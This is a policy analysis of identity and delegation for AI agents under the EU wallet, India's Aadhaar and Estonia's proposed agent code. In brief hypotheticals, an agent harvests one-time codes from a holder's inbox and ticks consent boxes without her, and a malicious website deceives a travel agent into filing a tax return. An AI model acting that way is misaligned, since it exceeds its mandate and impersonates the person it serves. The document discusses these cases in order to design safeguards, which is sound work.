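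Companies use electronic seals in place of signatures. For these eIDAS requires control but not "sole" control, so automated sealing is easier to defend.

### Lending a credential without lending the wallet

With cryptography, Mari could let someone else present her data without giving them her wallet. Flamini, Gangemi and colleagues (2025) note in *On Delegation of Verifiable Presentations from mdoc and BBS Credentials* that delegation is on the roadmap for the wallet's reference implementation. They define a scheme in which the holder issues a delegation to another party, that party presents the credential on the holder's behalf, and the receiving service verifies the presentation.

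The scheme must be correct, meaning that the service accepts honest presentations, and unforgeable, meaning that nobody can produce an acceptable presentation without a delegation. A third property, unlinkability, means that services cannot tell when two presentations come from the same credential. Flamini and colleagues construct one version for mdoc and another for BBS, a type of signature that lets the holder create a fresh proof for each presentation without revealing the signature.

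The architecture framework already supports mdoc, but the mdoc version does not offer unlinkability, because an mdoc contains the same signed list of hashes every time it is presented and services that compare their records can recognise it. The BBS version offers unlinkability, but issuers, wallets and receiving services would have to adopt another format. With either version, receiving services also need new software to verify delegated presentations.

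An agent could presumably take the place of the other party, since the mathematics requires only keys, not a human. That would remove the worst feature of the borrowed wallet, which is that the agent needs Mari's PIN. But permission to present a credential is not a mandate to act for its holder. The tax board would know that Mari let someone show her identity data, and would still need to know whether that person or agent may change her refund account.

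### Do the existing rules suffice?

An October 2025 opinion post on Finextra, a financial technology site, argues that the wallet already supports agents because it can carry credentials stating that X may act for Y. According to the post, the same mandate can bind an agent that signs contracts or files documents. Slides from a 2026 workshop of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, propose assigning responsibility for each of an agent's actions to an existing legal subject, and list eIDAS qualified attestations among the tools for this.

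The Brussels think tank CEPS disagrees. Its *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) argues that EU law is built around people and organisations and has no reliable way to attribute an agent's actions. CEPS calls for a dedicated infrastructure, including cryptographic identities for agents and secure protocols for dealing with humans. Without it, CEPS warns, impersonation could become impossible to tell from legitimate activity.

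The WE BUILD consortium, which runs the pilot that the shopping group belongs to, takes a position in between. It has nearly 200 partners, according to Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets*, and is testing 13 uses of the wallet in business and payments, as Betaalvereniging's *European WE BUILD pilots with EUDI Wallet launched* reports. In February 2026 it published a non-paper, an informal contribution to policy debate, under the title WE BUILD's *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2026). Its signatories include people from Google, Visa, Ericsson and Bosch, all of which have a commercial interest in the outcome. (Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* later presented the non-paper as new, but the title and quotations match the February text.)

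WE BUILD's example is an agent told to buy shoes of a particular model in size 37 for at most €100, and only from a genuine merchant. The wallet framework could help confirm who owns the payment account, that the agent belongs to that person, and that the merchant or the merchant's agent is real. This last check would also help legitimate agents, which merchants now block because they look like bots. The non-paper describes these capabilities but does not specify an attestation format or legal rule that would provide them. It asks the EU to develop a strategy for safe agents based on the two wallet frameworks, standards bodies to work on connecting wallets and agents, and everyone to run pilots before regulating. The Siros Foundation, which helped write the non-paper, says in an interview in The Paypers' *Closing the AI agent identity gap* that there is really no leading European initiative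 on identity for agents.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all agents alike. The optimists have a good case where a company runs the agent. The company has a legal identity, can hold an attestation and can answer for what its software does. The remaining work is mostly settling formats and persuading receiving services to read them. CEPS does not show that such an agent needs a new kind of identity. But the optimists assume that a mandate which binds a person can also bind a program. eIDAS contains no such rule, which leaves a real gap when Mari runs the agent on her own laptop.

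A member state could try to close this gap alone. The European Union allows states to add functions to their wallets under national law, as long as these comply with the common requirements, including sole control. Estonia could therefore add mandates for agents to its wallet, but the Portuguese tax office would not have to accept them.

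## Does Aadhaar allow anyone to act for the holder?

Aadhaar has no counterpart to Estonia's mandates. A request to India's identity database concerns only the holder, and the database only checks whether the fingerprint, face, code or personal details in the request match the record under the holder's number. Parents may consent to a check on their child, and companies may run checks for one another, but a holder cannot use Aadhaar to authorise an accountant, a brother or an AI agent. The Indian records closest to Mari's instructions are in finance, outside Aadhaar.

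### A number and a database

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives residents a twelve-digit Aadhaar number that stays the same for life. When people enrol, UIDAI collects their personal details and biometrics and checks that they do not already have a number. Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026, according to the government press release *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (PIB, 2026).

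To authenticate with Aadhaar, holders supply either something that UIDAI can compare with its records or a code that it has just sent them. Unlike an Estonian login, this doesn't need a private key.

UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021* provide for two kinds of answer to an authentication request. One is a yes or no, without any personal data. The other is e-KYC (electronic "know your customer", the identity check that banks and phone companies must make), which returns data such as the holder's name, address, date of birth and photograph. The holder must use biometrics or a one-time code for e-KYC, but matching personal details can be enough for a yes or no.

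By September 2026 Aadhaar handled about 100 million authentications a day for more than 600 organisations, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

### From the holder to the database and back

Suppose Asha, who lives in Pune, opens a bank account on her phone. The bank is what Indian law calls a requesting entity, and the request takes this route:

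1. Asha enters her Aadhaar number in the bank's app, or a virtual ID, a replaceable 16-digit number that stands in for it. She adds a fingerprint, an iris or face scan, or a one-time code.
2. The app encrypts these data on the device, along with the time. Fingerprint and iris readers must be registered devices.
3. The bank's server adds the bank's code and licence key, a transaction number and a statement that Asha has consented. It signs the request.
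4. An authentication service agency, which has a secure connection to UIDAI, forwards the request to the central database.
5. The database finds the record under Asha's number and compares her data with that record alone.
6. UIDAI returns a signed yes or no, or the encrypted e-KYC data. The reply also contains a token that stands for Asha at this bank and differs from her token at any other.
7. The bank notifies Asha of the result, the time and the purpose.

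In September 2026 UIDAI launched face authentication software that lets partner banks and businesses run the check on their own servers, according to News On AIR's *UIDAI launches new software to simplify Aadhaar Authentication* (2026). Some requests may therefore soon take a shorter route.

UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019) lists the fields of an authentication request, which identify the holder, the organisation making the request, any partner organisation it is acting for, and the device that captured the biometrics. No field identifies a representative or describes a mandate. The closest is the "care of" line in the holder's address.

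The bank can't add a field of its own, because UIDAI rejects requests that contain extra data. The bank could put a mandate's reference number into the transaction number, which can hold 50 characters and which UIDAI returns unchanged. But UIDAI would not check the mandate, so the bank would still have to keep and enforce it in its own systems.

### Consent to a check

Before authenticating Asha, the bank must tell her, in the local language as well, what information it will receive, how it will use it, and how else she could identify herself. It must then get her consent, preferably electronically, and keep a record of it. Asha can later withdraw her consent to the bank storing her e-KYC data, and the bank must then delete the data. A December 2025 amendment changed much about offline checks but did not change these rules.

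The request has a mandatory field for the holder's consent that accepts only "Y", so UIDAI depends on the bank having asked the holder. UIDAI's *Aadhaar e-KYC API Specification* (2019) has a similar field for consent to the release of personal data, which also accepts only "Y".

This consent allows the bank to check who Asha is and to use the result for a stated purpose. It is much narrower than a mandate because it does not allow anyone to act in her name.

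The rules let someone else decide only for children. For anyone under 18, the bank must inform a parent or guardian and obtain their consent, and it keeps a record of this. The request still contains the child's number and biometrics or code. It has no field for the parent's number, and the database does not check whether the adult has custody. A parent can therefore agree to the check but, unlike Estonian parents using their Health Portal, cannot log in as a parent. The 2021 text has no similar consent rule for adults under guardianship.

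### Companies acting for companies

In discussions of Aadhaar, "delegation" usually refers to arrangements between organisations. An authentication user agency (AUA), which has its own access to Aadhaar, can let another organisation (a sub-AUA) run checks through it if UIDAI approves. For example, according to Digital India, the country's 352 district cooperative banks can use the Aadhaar systems of 34 state cooperative banks instead of building their own.

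The application form in UIDAI's *Appointment of Sub-Authentication User Agency and Sub-eKYC User Agency* (2025) resembles a mandate. It names both organisations, the purpose, the legal basis for the checks and the kinds of authentication the sub-AUA will use. The sub-AUA gets its own code and licence key, which it may not share, so UIDAI can distinguish the two organisations. Both are liable if either breaks the rules.

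But the holder is not a party to any of this. If the company behind Asha's agent became a sub-AUA, it could ask UIDAI whether someone is Asha, but it would gain no right to open an account for her. It would also have to show a legal basis, undergo yearly audits and run systems that can handle at least 100,000 authentications a month. These requirements would be hard for a small developer to meet, and someone who runs an agent on a laptop could not realistically meet them.

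### What a match proves

An Aadhaar check that uses biometrics or a code generally proves that the holder was present, or at least had their phone. A check of personal details doesn't prove this, although Aadhaar is often assumed to.

| What the request contains | What a "yes" establishes | Could an agent supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth or address | Someone knew the details on file | Yes, once it has the details |
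| One-time code | Someone could read a message to the holder's phone or email | Yes, if it can read the messages |
| Fingerprint or iris | A registered device captured a matching sample | No, unless it defeats the device's checks |
| Face | A camera captured a matching face that passed the checks for a live person | No, unless it defeats those checks |

The methods in the first two rows are often used. Personal details and one-time codes each accounted for 19% of all authentications up to March 2026, and biometrics for 62%, according to UIDAI's slides in ID4Africa's *Identity & Digital Frontiers*.

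Email is the weakest route for this purpose. UIDAI's *Aadhaar OTP Request API* (2018) counts access to an email account as something a person "has", like a phone, and the API sends the code by both text message and email by default. Reading someone's email is among the most ordinary jobs for an AI agent. If Asha has registered an email address and her agent reads that inbox, the agent may be able to collect codes without her involvement.

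Even a fingerprint check shows little about who acts afterwards. Asha can press her finger on a reader and then leave the rest of the application to an agent. Like an Estonian login, the database check confirms her identity only at that moment.

### When an agent passes on the code

Suppose Asha stays awake and asks an agent to open the account. The agent fills in the bank's form and enters her virtual ID. The bank asks UIDAI for a code, and UIDAI texts it to Asha. She copies it into her chat with the agent, which enters it on the bank's page.

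UIDAI's safeguards don't stop this. Only one code per person is valid at a time, and it soon expires. The bank has to use the same transaction number when it requests the code and when it submits it, which is meant to keep other applications from using an intercepted code. Here, the bank that requested the code submits the correct one for the same transaction, so the database returns a yes and the bank records that Asha authenticated herself.

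Using the holder's code to act for them is impersonation, like the borrowed Estonian login. It is less serious than giving an agent the PINs of a Smart-ID, because the code expires quickly and is tied to one transaction.

The law is unsettled on whether software may relay a one-time code for the holder. The 2021 regulations require the holder to provide the code together with the Aadhaar number, and require the requesting entity's software to collect the code from the holder. Read strictly, this means Asha has to enter the code herself, but on a looser reading she could provide it through a tool she chooses, such as dictation software. The rules on one-time codes do not mention software that passes a code on. The Aadhaar Act's offence of impersonation doesn't obviously apply, since it concerns false demographic or biometric information.

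The looser reading is at least defensible when Asha knows what each code is for. UIDAI assumes in its specification that the holder is aware of the transaction, and it tells applications not to request a code unless the holder has asked for the service.

An agent that takes codes from an inbox overnight is much harder to defend. The bank must inform Asha and obtain her consent before it authenticates her, and here the agent reads the notice and ticks the box. She may have told the agent in general terms to go ahead, but the regulations name only one case in which someone else consents for the holder, a parent or guardian for a child, which suggests that an adult has to consent in person. If so, the bank would have sent UIDAI a "Y" for consent it never obtained, and it would have no way of noticing.

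### The Aadhaar app

On 28 January 2026 UIDAI launched a new app, partly to replace the paper copies of Aadhaar cards that hotels and offices collect (The Hindu, *UIDAI launches new Aadhaar app*, 2026). The app had nearly 60 million downloads by September. To register, a holder enters the Aadhaar number, selects the phone's SIM card, passes a face check and sets a six-digit PIN (UIDAI, *Authentication Requesting Agency*).

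The app supports what Indian law calls offline verification. The organisation checks data that UIDAI has signed in advance instead of sending an authentication request to the central database, though the phone may well be online. Vivek Chandra Verma, a deputy director general of UIDAI, describes a hotel check-in in Open Magazine's *Aadhaar 2.0*. The guest scans a QR code, sees who is asking for the data and why, and approves the request before the hotel receives the data.

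UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025) introduced the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential, which is effectively an attestation, though it isn't called one. It can contain the last four digits of the Aadhaar number and the holder's name, address, gender, date of birth and photograph. The holder may share all of it or only part, so a cinema, for example, can learn that a customer is over 18 without learning her name.

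The technology is similar to the EU wallet's, and UIDAI's slides list mdoc and OpenID4VP. The credential already works in the Aadhaar app and Google Wallet. Support in Samsung's wallet and the government's DigiLocker is planned. Holders downloaded 21 million credentials in three months.

Organisations must register with UIDAI to receive these credentials through the app. UIDAI had taken on 300 offline verifiers by 5 November 2026, according to Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026).

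#### Could an agent carry the credential?

An agent could hold signed Aadhaar data as a file. Holders can download an older kind of signed document, the Aadhaar Paperless Offline e-KYC, and nothing technical prevents Asha from uploading it to an agent. The signature would show a verifier that the data are genuine, but the verifier would still have to establish that they belong to whoever is presenting them. Before the 2025 amendment, according to Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication and offline verification amendment rules*, there were two recognised ways to do this, comparing the photograph with a live image or sending a code to the holder's phone. An agent could relay that code as well as the file.

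The amendment adds offline face verification, which compares a live image with the photograph stored in the holder's app. This check would stop an agent from acting alone, but verification may take place "with or without" the face check. A hotel that skips it accepts data from anyone who can open the app and approve the request.

Families may face this problem before agents do. The Aadhaar app allows up to five profiles on one phone so that a household with a single smartphone can use it. A daughter who keeps her father's profile on her phone could presumably share his data for him. The verifier would see the father's credential but nothing to show that his daughter had shared it.

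Verma also told Open Magazine that offline verification "cannot be performed on behalf of another person". He seems to have been restating a regulation about verifiers, not describing a ban on representatives. The regulation bars any entity from performing offline verification on behalf of another entity or person. The company running Asha's agent therefore could not verify her data for a hotel and pass on the result. It also could not share data it had received as a verifier, except as the Aadhaar Act and its regulations allow. The rule does not address whether Asha may let a program operate her own app. However, the definition of the credential says that the holder shares it.

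UIDAI has some room to extend the credential, because it can specify "other information" for it to contain besides the listed data. A statement that a certain agent may share Asha's address until Friday might qualify. But under the same definition, the credential is for verifying the holder's demographic information or photograph, and a mandate to open an account or file a tax return is neither. Adding such a mandate would probably require another amendment, as well as banks and tax offices willing to act on it.

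### Delegation in finance

Three Indian systems outside Aadhaar record permissions in a more useful form.

Account aggregators are companies that pass a customer's financial data from one institution to another, say from a bank to a lender. Under the Reserve Bank of India's 2016 directions, each transfer needs a standard consent record. It contains the customer's identity, the kind of data, the purpose, the recipient, the consent's start and end dates, and the aggregator's signature. It also gives an address for sending a notice each time someone uses the consent. The record is far more precise than Aadhaar's "Y", and the customer can revoke the consent.

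An agent that compares loans could use such a record, but the directions limit recipients to firms under a financial regulator, and most agent developers are not regulated this way. Aggregators also may not carry out transactions for customers. The consent record would cover only the first of Mari's wishes, that the agent may read her data.

Consent managers are similar companies for personal data in general. Under India's 2023 data protection law, they act on a person's behalf in giving, reviewing and withdrawing consent. The rules of November 2025 require them to record each consent given, refused or withdrawn, and the rules on their registration were to take effect a year later. Indian law thus lets a company act as an intermediary between people and the organisations that hold their data, but only to handle consent. The company's records do not establish that it may sign or file anything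 for them.

India's instant payment system, UPI, comes closest to what Mari wants. Since 2024, its UPI Circle feature has let an account holder allow up to five other people to pay from the account. Under partial delegation, the holder approves every payment. Full delegation lets the other person pay alone within limits, which at launch were 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month.

The other person uses their own UPI ID, so this is delegation rather than impersonation. The limit is enforced outside that person's app. The record specifies who may pay, from whose account and how much. If the second person were replaced by an agent with its own ID, Mari's €300 limit would be easy to express.

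Agents have also started to pay through UPI. In October 2025 NPCI, which runs UPI, announced a pilot with the payment company Razorpay and OpenAI in which people could shop and pay inside ChatGPT. The pilot relied partly on a feature that lets users set money aside for a particular merchant, who can then collect several payments up to that sum. If the agent orders the wrong thing, the loss is limited to the money set aside.

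None of these records could serve as an identity. A shop that receives a UPI payment knows it has been paid, but not whether the agent may collect a prescription or change an address. Their format is useful because it includes a named recipient, a limit and a way to end the permission. Aadhaar has no equivalent for holders.

### What UIDAI expects

At a financial technology conference in Mumbai on 9 September 2026, UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, said he expects agents to use Aadhaar and predicted that agentic uses would grow a lot over the next three years. He said people might delegate authentication to agents instead of doing it themselves (Kanchwala, 2026, *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*). He did not announce a rule, a credential for agents or a date.

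Another speaker, Jitendra Gupta of the financial company Jupiter, made the most concrete proposal. He suggested agents with narrow permissions, such as one that can use only proof of age, or one that can share only an address and a photograph to check a guest into a hotel. The app's selective sharing would be a natural basis for this. However, the hotel would also need to know that an agent was presenting the data and that Asha had allowed it, and the current credential is not designed to show either.

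All of Gupta's examples also involve sharing data. That would be a sensible place for UIDAI to start, because an agent that can disclose only Asha's age can do little harm with her identity, but such an agent could not open an account or file a return.

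## What would Estonia's agent code do, and what do its critics say?

UIDAI's chairman expects agents to use Aadhaar but has announced no rules for them. Estonia's cabinet has already approved a bill that would let Mari register an "agent code". The code would be a second identifier belonging to her, which her software would use instead of her existing one. The tax board could use the code to look up whose agent it was dealing with, which is the first of the four tests. Critics' most serious objection is that a code does little good, and could do harm, unless the agent also has a secure way to log in.

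### From June to November 2026

The idea came from the Eesti.ai advisory board, which Prime Minister Kristen Michal had started. On 16 June Michal wrote on social media that he had approved the board's proposal for an "AI personal identification code", according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The official announcement of "AI ID codes" followed the next day. At that point the Government of Estonia intended them for agents acting for people, companies or organisations, and wanted others to be able to verify and audit what the agents did. Michal also wanted to move quickly so that Estonia would be the first country with official digital identities for AI agents.

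The announcement caused some confusion. Bloomberg's headline was "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former Estonian minister wrote about the first official non-human member of society. Ilves, who collected these reactions in August, thinks that nearly all of the coverage missed the point. In his account, Estonia is not aiming to give agents new rights or legal personhood. It wants to extend to them the identifiers and mandates that people already use. He was giving his personal view of public discussions, not government policy, and described the design roughly as follows:

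- The code has the same format as an Estonian personal code but comes from a visibly different series, probably starting with 9.
- A separate register holds the codes and ties each one to its owner.
- The owner is a natural person, and perhaps could also be a company.
- Mandates attach to the code and set out what software using it may do.

In this design, Ilves calls the code a "digital twin" of the person, who can link it to one agent or to many. It does not identify any particular agent. He credits the reasoning to Taavi Kotka, another former government chief information officer. Kotka notes that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day, and argues that that person needs one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

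By October there was a draft law. Officials had 12 days to review it, and the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, wanted to speed up its adoption, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The initial plan would have let individuals and companies each register more than one agent. By 26 October the government had narrowed the plan, Daily Baltic reported. At first only individuals would be able to register agents, with one each, and the government would see how this worked before going further.

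On 12 November the cabinet approved the bill Vahtras had presented. The bill is meant to make clear whether a person or their agent is acting, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The newspaper also reports that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The bill becomes law only if parliament passes it.

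The agent code bill of 12 November would amend the Public Information Act, Teige notes. It is easy to confuse with another bill the government approved that month, which amends the same Act but deals with the data tracker, a service that shows people which state agencies have looked at their data. The tracker now covers 22 databases and would grow to about 300, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). Parliament had already amended the Act in February, but that change created the database for mandates and consents and did not cover agent codes.

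### How an agent would use the code

Suppose that parliament passes the bill and the tax board accepts agent codes. Under the design that Ilves describes, Mari's tax return might go like this:

1. Mari logs in with her own Smart-ID and asks for an agent code.
2. The register creates a code starting with 9 and records that it belongs to her.
3. Mari grants a mandate to this code. It covers reading her tax data, submitting her return and paying up to €300, and it ends on 30 April.
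4. The agent logs in to the tax board under the code.
5. The tax board looks up the owner of the code and the mandate, and refuses anything that the mandate doesn't cover.

Steps 3 and 5 are close to what Estonian services already do for accountants. Because the agent's code would look like a personal code, Mari could enter it where she would otherwise enter an accountant's. The code would also stay the same when she updated or replaced the software, so her mandates would remain valid.

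Using the same format has a small drawback. The first digit of a personal code stands for the holder's sex and century of birth, and the next six give the date of birth. The first digits 1 to 8 already have meanings, which leaves 9 free. But developers would have to change any program that works out a customer's age from the code, because agents have no date of birth.

The design might also ease a legal problem. A Pääsuke mandate that names software as the representative probably has no effect in civil law. But if the code is a second identifier for Mari, the mandate's recipient is arguably Mari herself, and the entry in Pääsuke is a limit she sets on her own tool. Vahtras seems to see it this way, as she said the codes would not give AI agents their own identities but would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That is more modest than the June announcement,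 which promised digital identities for AI agents.

The consequences of this reading are less clear when the agent exceeds its limits. If everything done under the code counts as Mari's own act, the tax board might argue that a return the agent filed outside its mandate still binds her. Someone dealing with an accountant could not simply assume that acts outside the accountant's mandate bind the client.

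Most of the criticism concerns step 4. Like a personal code, an agent code doesn't let anyone log in by itself.

### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to build Estonia's digital state. It sent 11 pages of comments on the draft. According to Daily Baltic, Cybernetica called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and inadequately prepared, warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as it stood, and recommended that ministries not approve it. (Cybernetica developed the cryptography behind Smart-ID, so it knows the field well. It might also profit if the state required stronger credentials for agents.)

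Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told the broadcaster ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. He thinks agents must be able to log in and sign with security "comparable to an ID card" or the phone-based credentials that people use. He warned that overall security could fall if agents were less secure than that and users gave them broad authority.

A simple model shows why the two conditions matter together. Let *c* be any login or other channel through which a service will carry out an action *x* in Mari's name, and let *s*(*c*) be how hard it is for an attacker to take over that channel. An attacker picks the easiest one, so the protection of *x* is

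*S*(*x*) = min { *s*(*c*) : *c* allows *x* }.

Now Mari adds an agent with its own login, *a*. If *s*(*a*) is lower than the strength of her other credentials, *S*(*x*) drops to *s*(*a*) for every action in the agent's mandate and stays the same for all others. A poorly protected agent that is only allowed to read last year's return exposes only that return. If it is allowed to change the refund account, an attacker can steal Mari's refund without her PINs.

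Estonia could meet Ansper's objection with better credentials or narrower mandates. Narrower mandates are cheaper and fit with starting small. However, the October change limited how many agents a person can register, but not what the one agent may do. Ansper was worried about a single agent with a broad mandate and a weak login.

The comparison also depends on what people would do without an agent code. Someone who has told an agent her PINs has exposed everything those PINs open, so even a mediocre credential with a narrow mandate would be an improvement. For someone who would otherwise not use an agent, the same credential is a new risk. The number of people who share their PINs with agents will probably grow whatever parliament decides. This is a good reason to create a credential for agents soon, but not to accept a weak one for important transactions.

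#### Why "comparable to an ID card" is a high bar

Mari's ID card requires a PIN that she knows, so a thief who takes the card still lacks the PIN. An agent that works overnight has nobody to type in a PIN, so it has to store the PIN or work without one. If it stores the PIN, an attacker who takes over the agent gets both the key and the PIN, so the PIN adds almost no protection.

Secure hardware helps because it lets software use the key but not copy it, so an attacker who was locked out of the computer would lose access to the key. Until then, the attacker could use it as freely as the agent can. Something else therefore has to replace the PIN, such as a limit that the tax board enforces or a request for Mari's approval before anything risky. A standard for agents would have to assess the login and the mandate together, whereas the existing grades for electronic identities are mostly based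 on the login.

Signing is even harder to arrange. An agent can't be a signatory under EU law, so its code cannot come with a qualified electronic signature. Companies could automate their electronic seals instead, but individuals cannot create seals, and EU law has no ready equivalent for them. The government therefore narrowed the plan to individuals. Mari can still sign the finished return herself. If the tax board does not require a signature for each return, she can instead sign a mandate in advance and let the agent submit the return under it.

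### The ministries and the minister

No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The State Chancellery was the only government body that had, and it serves the prime minister, who had backed the idea from the start. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that the draft was ready.

The ministries' lack of approval is hard to interpret too. On 19 October Деловые ведомости reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the draft, while the other ministries had chosen to stay silent for now. Twelve days is little time to assess a new kind of identifier that could affect the tax board, the health system and the courts. Some ministries may have had objections, and others may not have finished reviewing it. The cabinet approved the bill about two and a half weeks after the news of the missed deadline, which left little time for a thorough redesign.

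Vahtras's main argument for the code is that people already give agents their credit card details to buy things like plane tickets, which is a security risk. She concludes that the state needs to regulate agents. This is a good argument for acting, but the example does not fit the agent code very well, because an airline wants a valid payment and a passenger's name and has no obvious reason to consult an Estonian register. A spending limit at the bank would protect the cardholder better.

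Her other reply, that the code only helps people distinguish themselves from their machines, addresses the fear that Estonia is creating artificial persons, but not Ansper's objection. If the agent code is no more secret than a personal code, anyone can copy it into a request. The tax board can't tell Mari's agent from an impostor's unless the agent can prove it is entitled to use the code.

### What would an entry in the register prove?

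If the tax board receives a request under Mari's agent code and finds the code in the register, it knows that the code exists and belongs to her. The register entry alone doesn't show whether her agent sent the request or whether she has authorised the requested action. Teige also considers it harder to establish who authorised an action than to recognise that an AI is acting. To establish both the sender and the authorisation, the tax board needs a credential for the agent and a mandate that it can check.

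An entry in the register also wouldn't show whether the software was any good. The agent could be a well-tested product or a program Mari wrote in an afternoon, and she could replace one with the other while keeping the same agent code. If services wanted to know which software they were dealing with, someone would have to update the register for every new version.

The government wants the code to show clearly whether a person or an agent is acting. A request made with the code presumably comes from software, but a request without it may come from Mari or from an agent using her Smart-ID session. Registration is voluntary, so people who find it easier to let an agent borrow their login can keep doing so. The code will work as a label for agents only if it is at least as convenient as a borrowed login, or if services become able to detect and refuse agents that don't use it.

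Convenience therefore affects security. If Mari has to approve every step under the agent code but log in only once under her own, she will be tempted to go back to her own. A code that lets the agent work overnight within a small mandate would give her a reason to use the safer method, because a thirty-minute session does not allow overnight work.

Privacy seems a smaller problem in Estonia than it would be elsewhere, because Estonian services already file Mari's records under one personal code. A single code for all her agents makes it easy to connect what they do at different services, but since it leads back to her personal code, it adds little to what those services can already connect. Aadhaar, by contrast, gives each organisation a different token for the same holder. The agent code could reveal something new to private companies that do not know Mari's personal code today, and the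 government would have to decide who may look up an agent's owner.

### Four ways to identify an agent

The agent code is one of several possible designs, which identify quite different things.

| Design | What the identifier refers to | Can the tax board tell Mari's agents apart? | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code per person | All software acting for Mari | Only if each agent also has its own key | A register, and credentials for the codes |
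| An identifier per instance | One running copy of an AI system | Yes | Issuers that keep information on each copy |
| A mandate bound to a key | Whatever program holds the key | Yes, if the agents don't share a key | A common format that services can read |
| Legal personality | The agent as a party in law | Only if the law defines where one agent ends | New law on agents' property and debts |

#### One code per person

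The great advantage of a single code is stability. Mari can change her software every week without having to tell the tax board.

The disadvantage appears when she runs several agents. If her tax agent and her travel agent use the same code and services see nothing else, each effectively has the permissions of both. A malicious hotel website could then deceive the travel agent into submitting a tax return. To avoid this, each agent needs its own credential under the shared code, and each mandate must specify the credential it covers. Ilves's design is compatible with this, since he describes the person's second identity as linked to agents and their delegations.

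Allowing only one agent per person also avoids the problem, but Mari may want help with both taxes and travel. She would then have to either give both jobs to one agent, which would hold all the permissions anyway, or let a second agent use her login.

#### An identifier for each instance

Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues proposed a much finer unit in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each instance of an AI system, such as a chat session, its own identifier and make information about that instance available to those who deal with it. Someone could then find out whether the system has a safety certificate, whom to contact to shut it down, or whom to investigate after an incident. They think identifiers are most useful when an AI system can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

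An instance identifier would help the tax board find out which copy of an agent submitted a faulty return, but it suits mandates less well. If Mari granted a mandate to one chat session, it would become useless when the session ended, and she would have to grant it again the next day. The tax board also needs to know about Mari's permission, and the identifier only provides information about the system.

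Agents are also hard to count. *How to Count AIs*, a law article on identifying agents and on liability for them, points out that AIs can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often a group of instances built on several models. Mari's tax agent might start five helpers to read five documents and then combine their results. It is not obvious whether the agent and its helpers need one identifier or six. This matters little for a mandate, as long as every helper stays within the same limits, but much more in an investigation, when one of the five may have misread a document.

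#### A mandate bound to a key

The third design needs no register of agents. It uses the kind of statement that Mari could sign with her EU wallet, which contains the agent's public key, its permissions and the start and end dates. When the agent asks the tax board to carry out an action, the tax board checks that

- Mari's signature on the statement is valid;
- the agent can sign a fresh random number with the matching private key;
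- the statement covers the action and has not expired;
- Mari has not withdrawn it.

The first three checks need only the statement, the agent's answer and Mari's certificate. Each agent can have its own key, so the travel agent gets no tax permissions. The second check also authenticates the agent, which a bare code does not do, although the strength of that authentication depends on where the agent keeps the key. A key in an ordinary file on Mari's laptop would fall well short of Ansper's standard.

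The last check is awkward because the tax board needs somewhere to find out whether Mari has changed her mind, which brings back some kind of shared record. She would also have no central list of the statements she had signed unless she kept one herself. After a few years of trying out agents, she might not remember which of them could still act for her.

#### Legal personality

A legal person can own property, owe debts and be a party to contracts. If agents had this status, Mari could authorise hers much as she would authorise an accounting firm, and the doubt about whether software can receive a mandate would disappear. But Mari would gain little protection, because an agent without money cannot compensate her for a lost refund. The law would also have to determine what happens to an agent's debts if someone copies or deletes the agent.

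Legal personality would not solve the technical problems either. An agent with full legal rights would still need keys to log in, and the tax board would still need to know the agent's limits. Despite the June headlines, Estonia does not propose legal personality for agents, and Mari's case does not require it.

The first and third designs work best together. A code gives services one stable reference to Mari's software, and gives Mari one place to see and end its permissions. Keys under the code let services authenticate each agent and tell agents apart. If Estonia had to choose one, the key-bound mandate would help Mari more because it can name, limit and authenticate an agent, while a code alone can only name it. Estonia could later add instance identifiers to the logs for services where an investigation might depend on a single session.

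### Aruait and the receiving services

An agent code is useful only if institutions such as the tax board know what to do with it. RIA is working on this in a separate project called Aruait, or Reason Reserve in English. The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million from the Government Office's innovation fund, with EU co-financing. Under RIA's division of the work, the agent code covers how a person or company grants authority to an agent, and Aruait covers how an institution verifies that authority, allows the right actions and keeps them traceable.

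The project has four parts. First, RIA wants to define how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do. Second, it will work out what services need to know about agents and those responsible for them, and whether existing systems can supply that information. Third, it will assess technical standards and write guidance for services that deal with agents. Finally, it will test agents in one complete service process, including the permission checks and the evidence of what the agents did.

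RIA separates three kinds of agent activity: retrieving information, performing an action such as submitting an application, and reaching a point where a person has to approve or sign. Permission for one should not imply permission for the next. In Mari's case, an agent allowed to read her tax data would need separate permission to submit her return, and even then she might still have to sign it.

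Aruait is also broader than the narrowed bill, because RIA wants businesses to be able to use agents too. This seems sensible, since companies already exchange data with the state by machine and can authorise one another in Pääsuke. A pilot with business software would therefore have fewer legal gaps to close than one with a program on a citizen's laptop. But the government would learn less from it about how ordinary people handle mandates, which is what it hopes to learn by starting with individuals.

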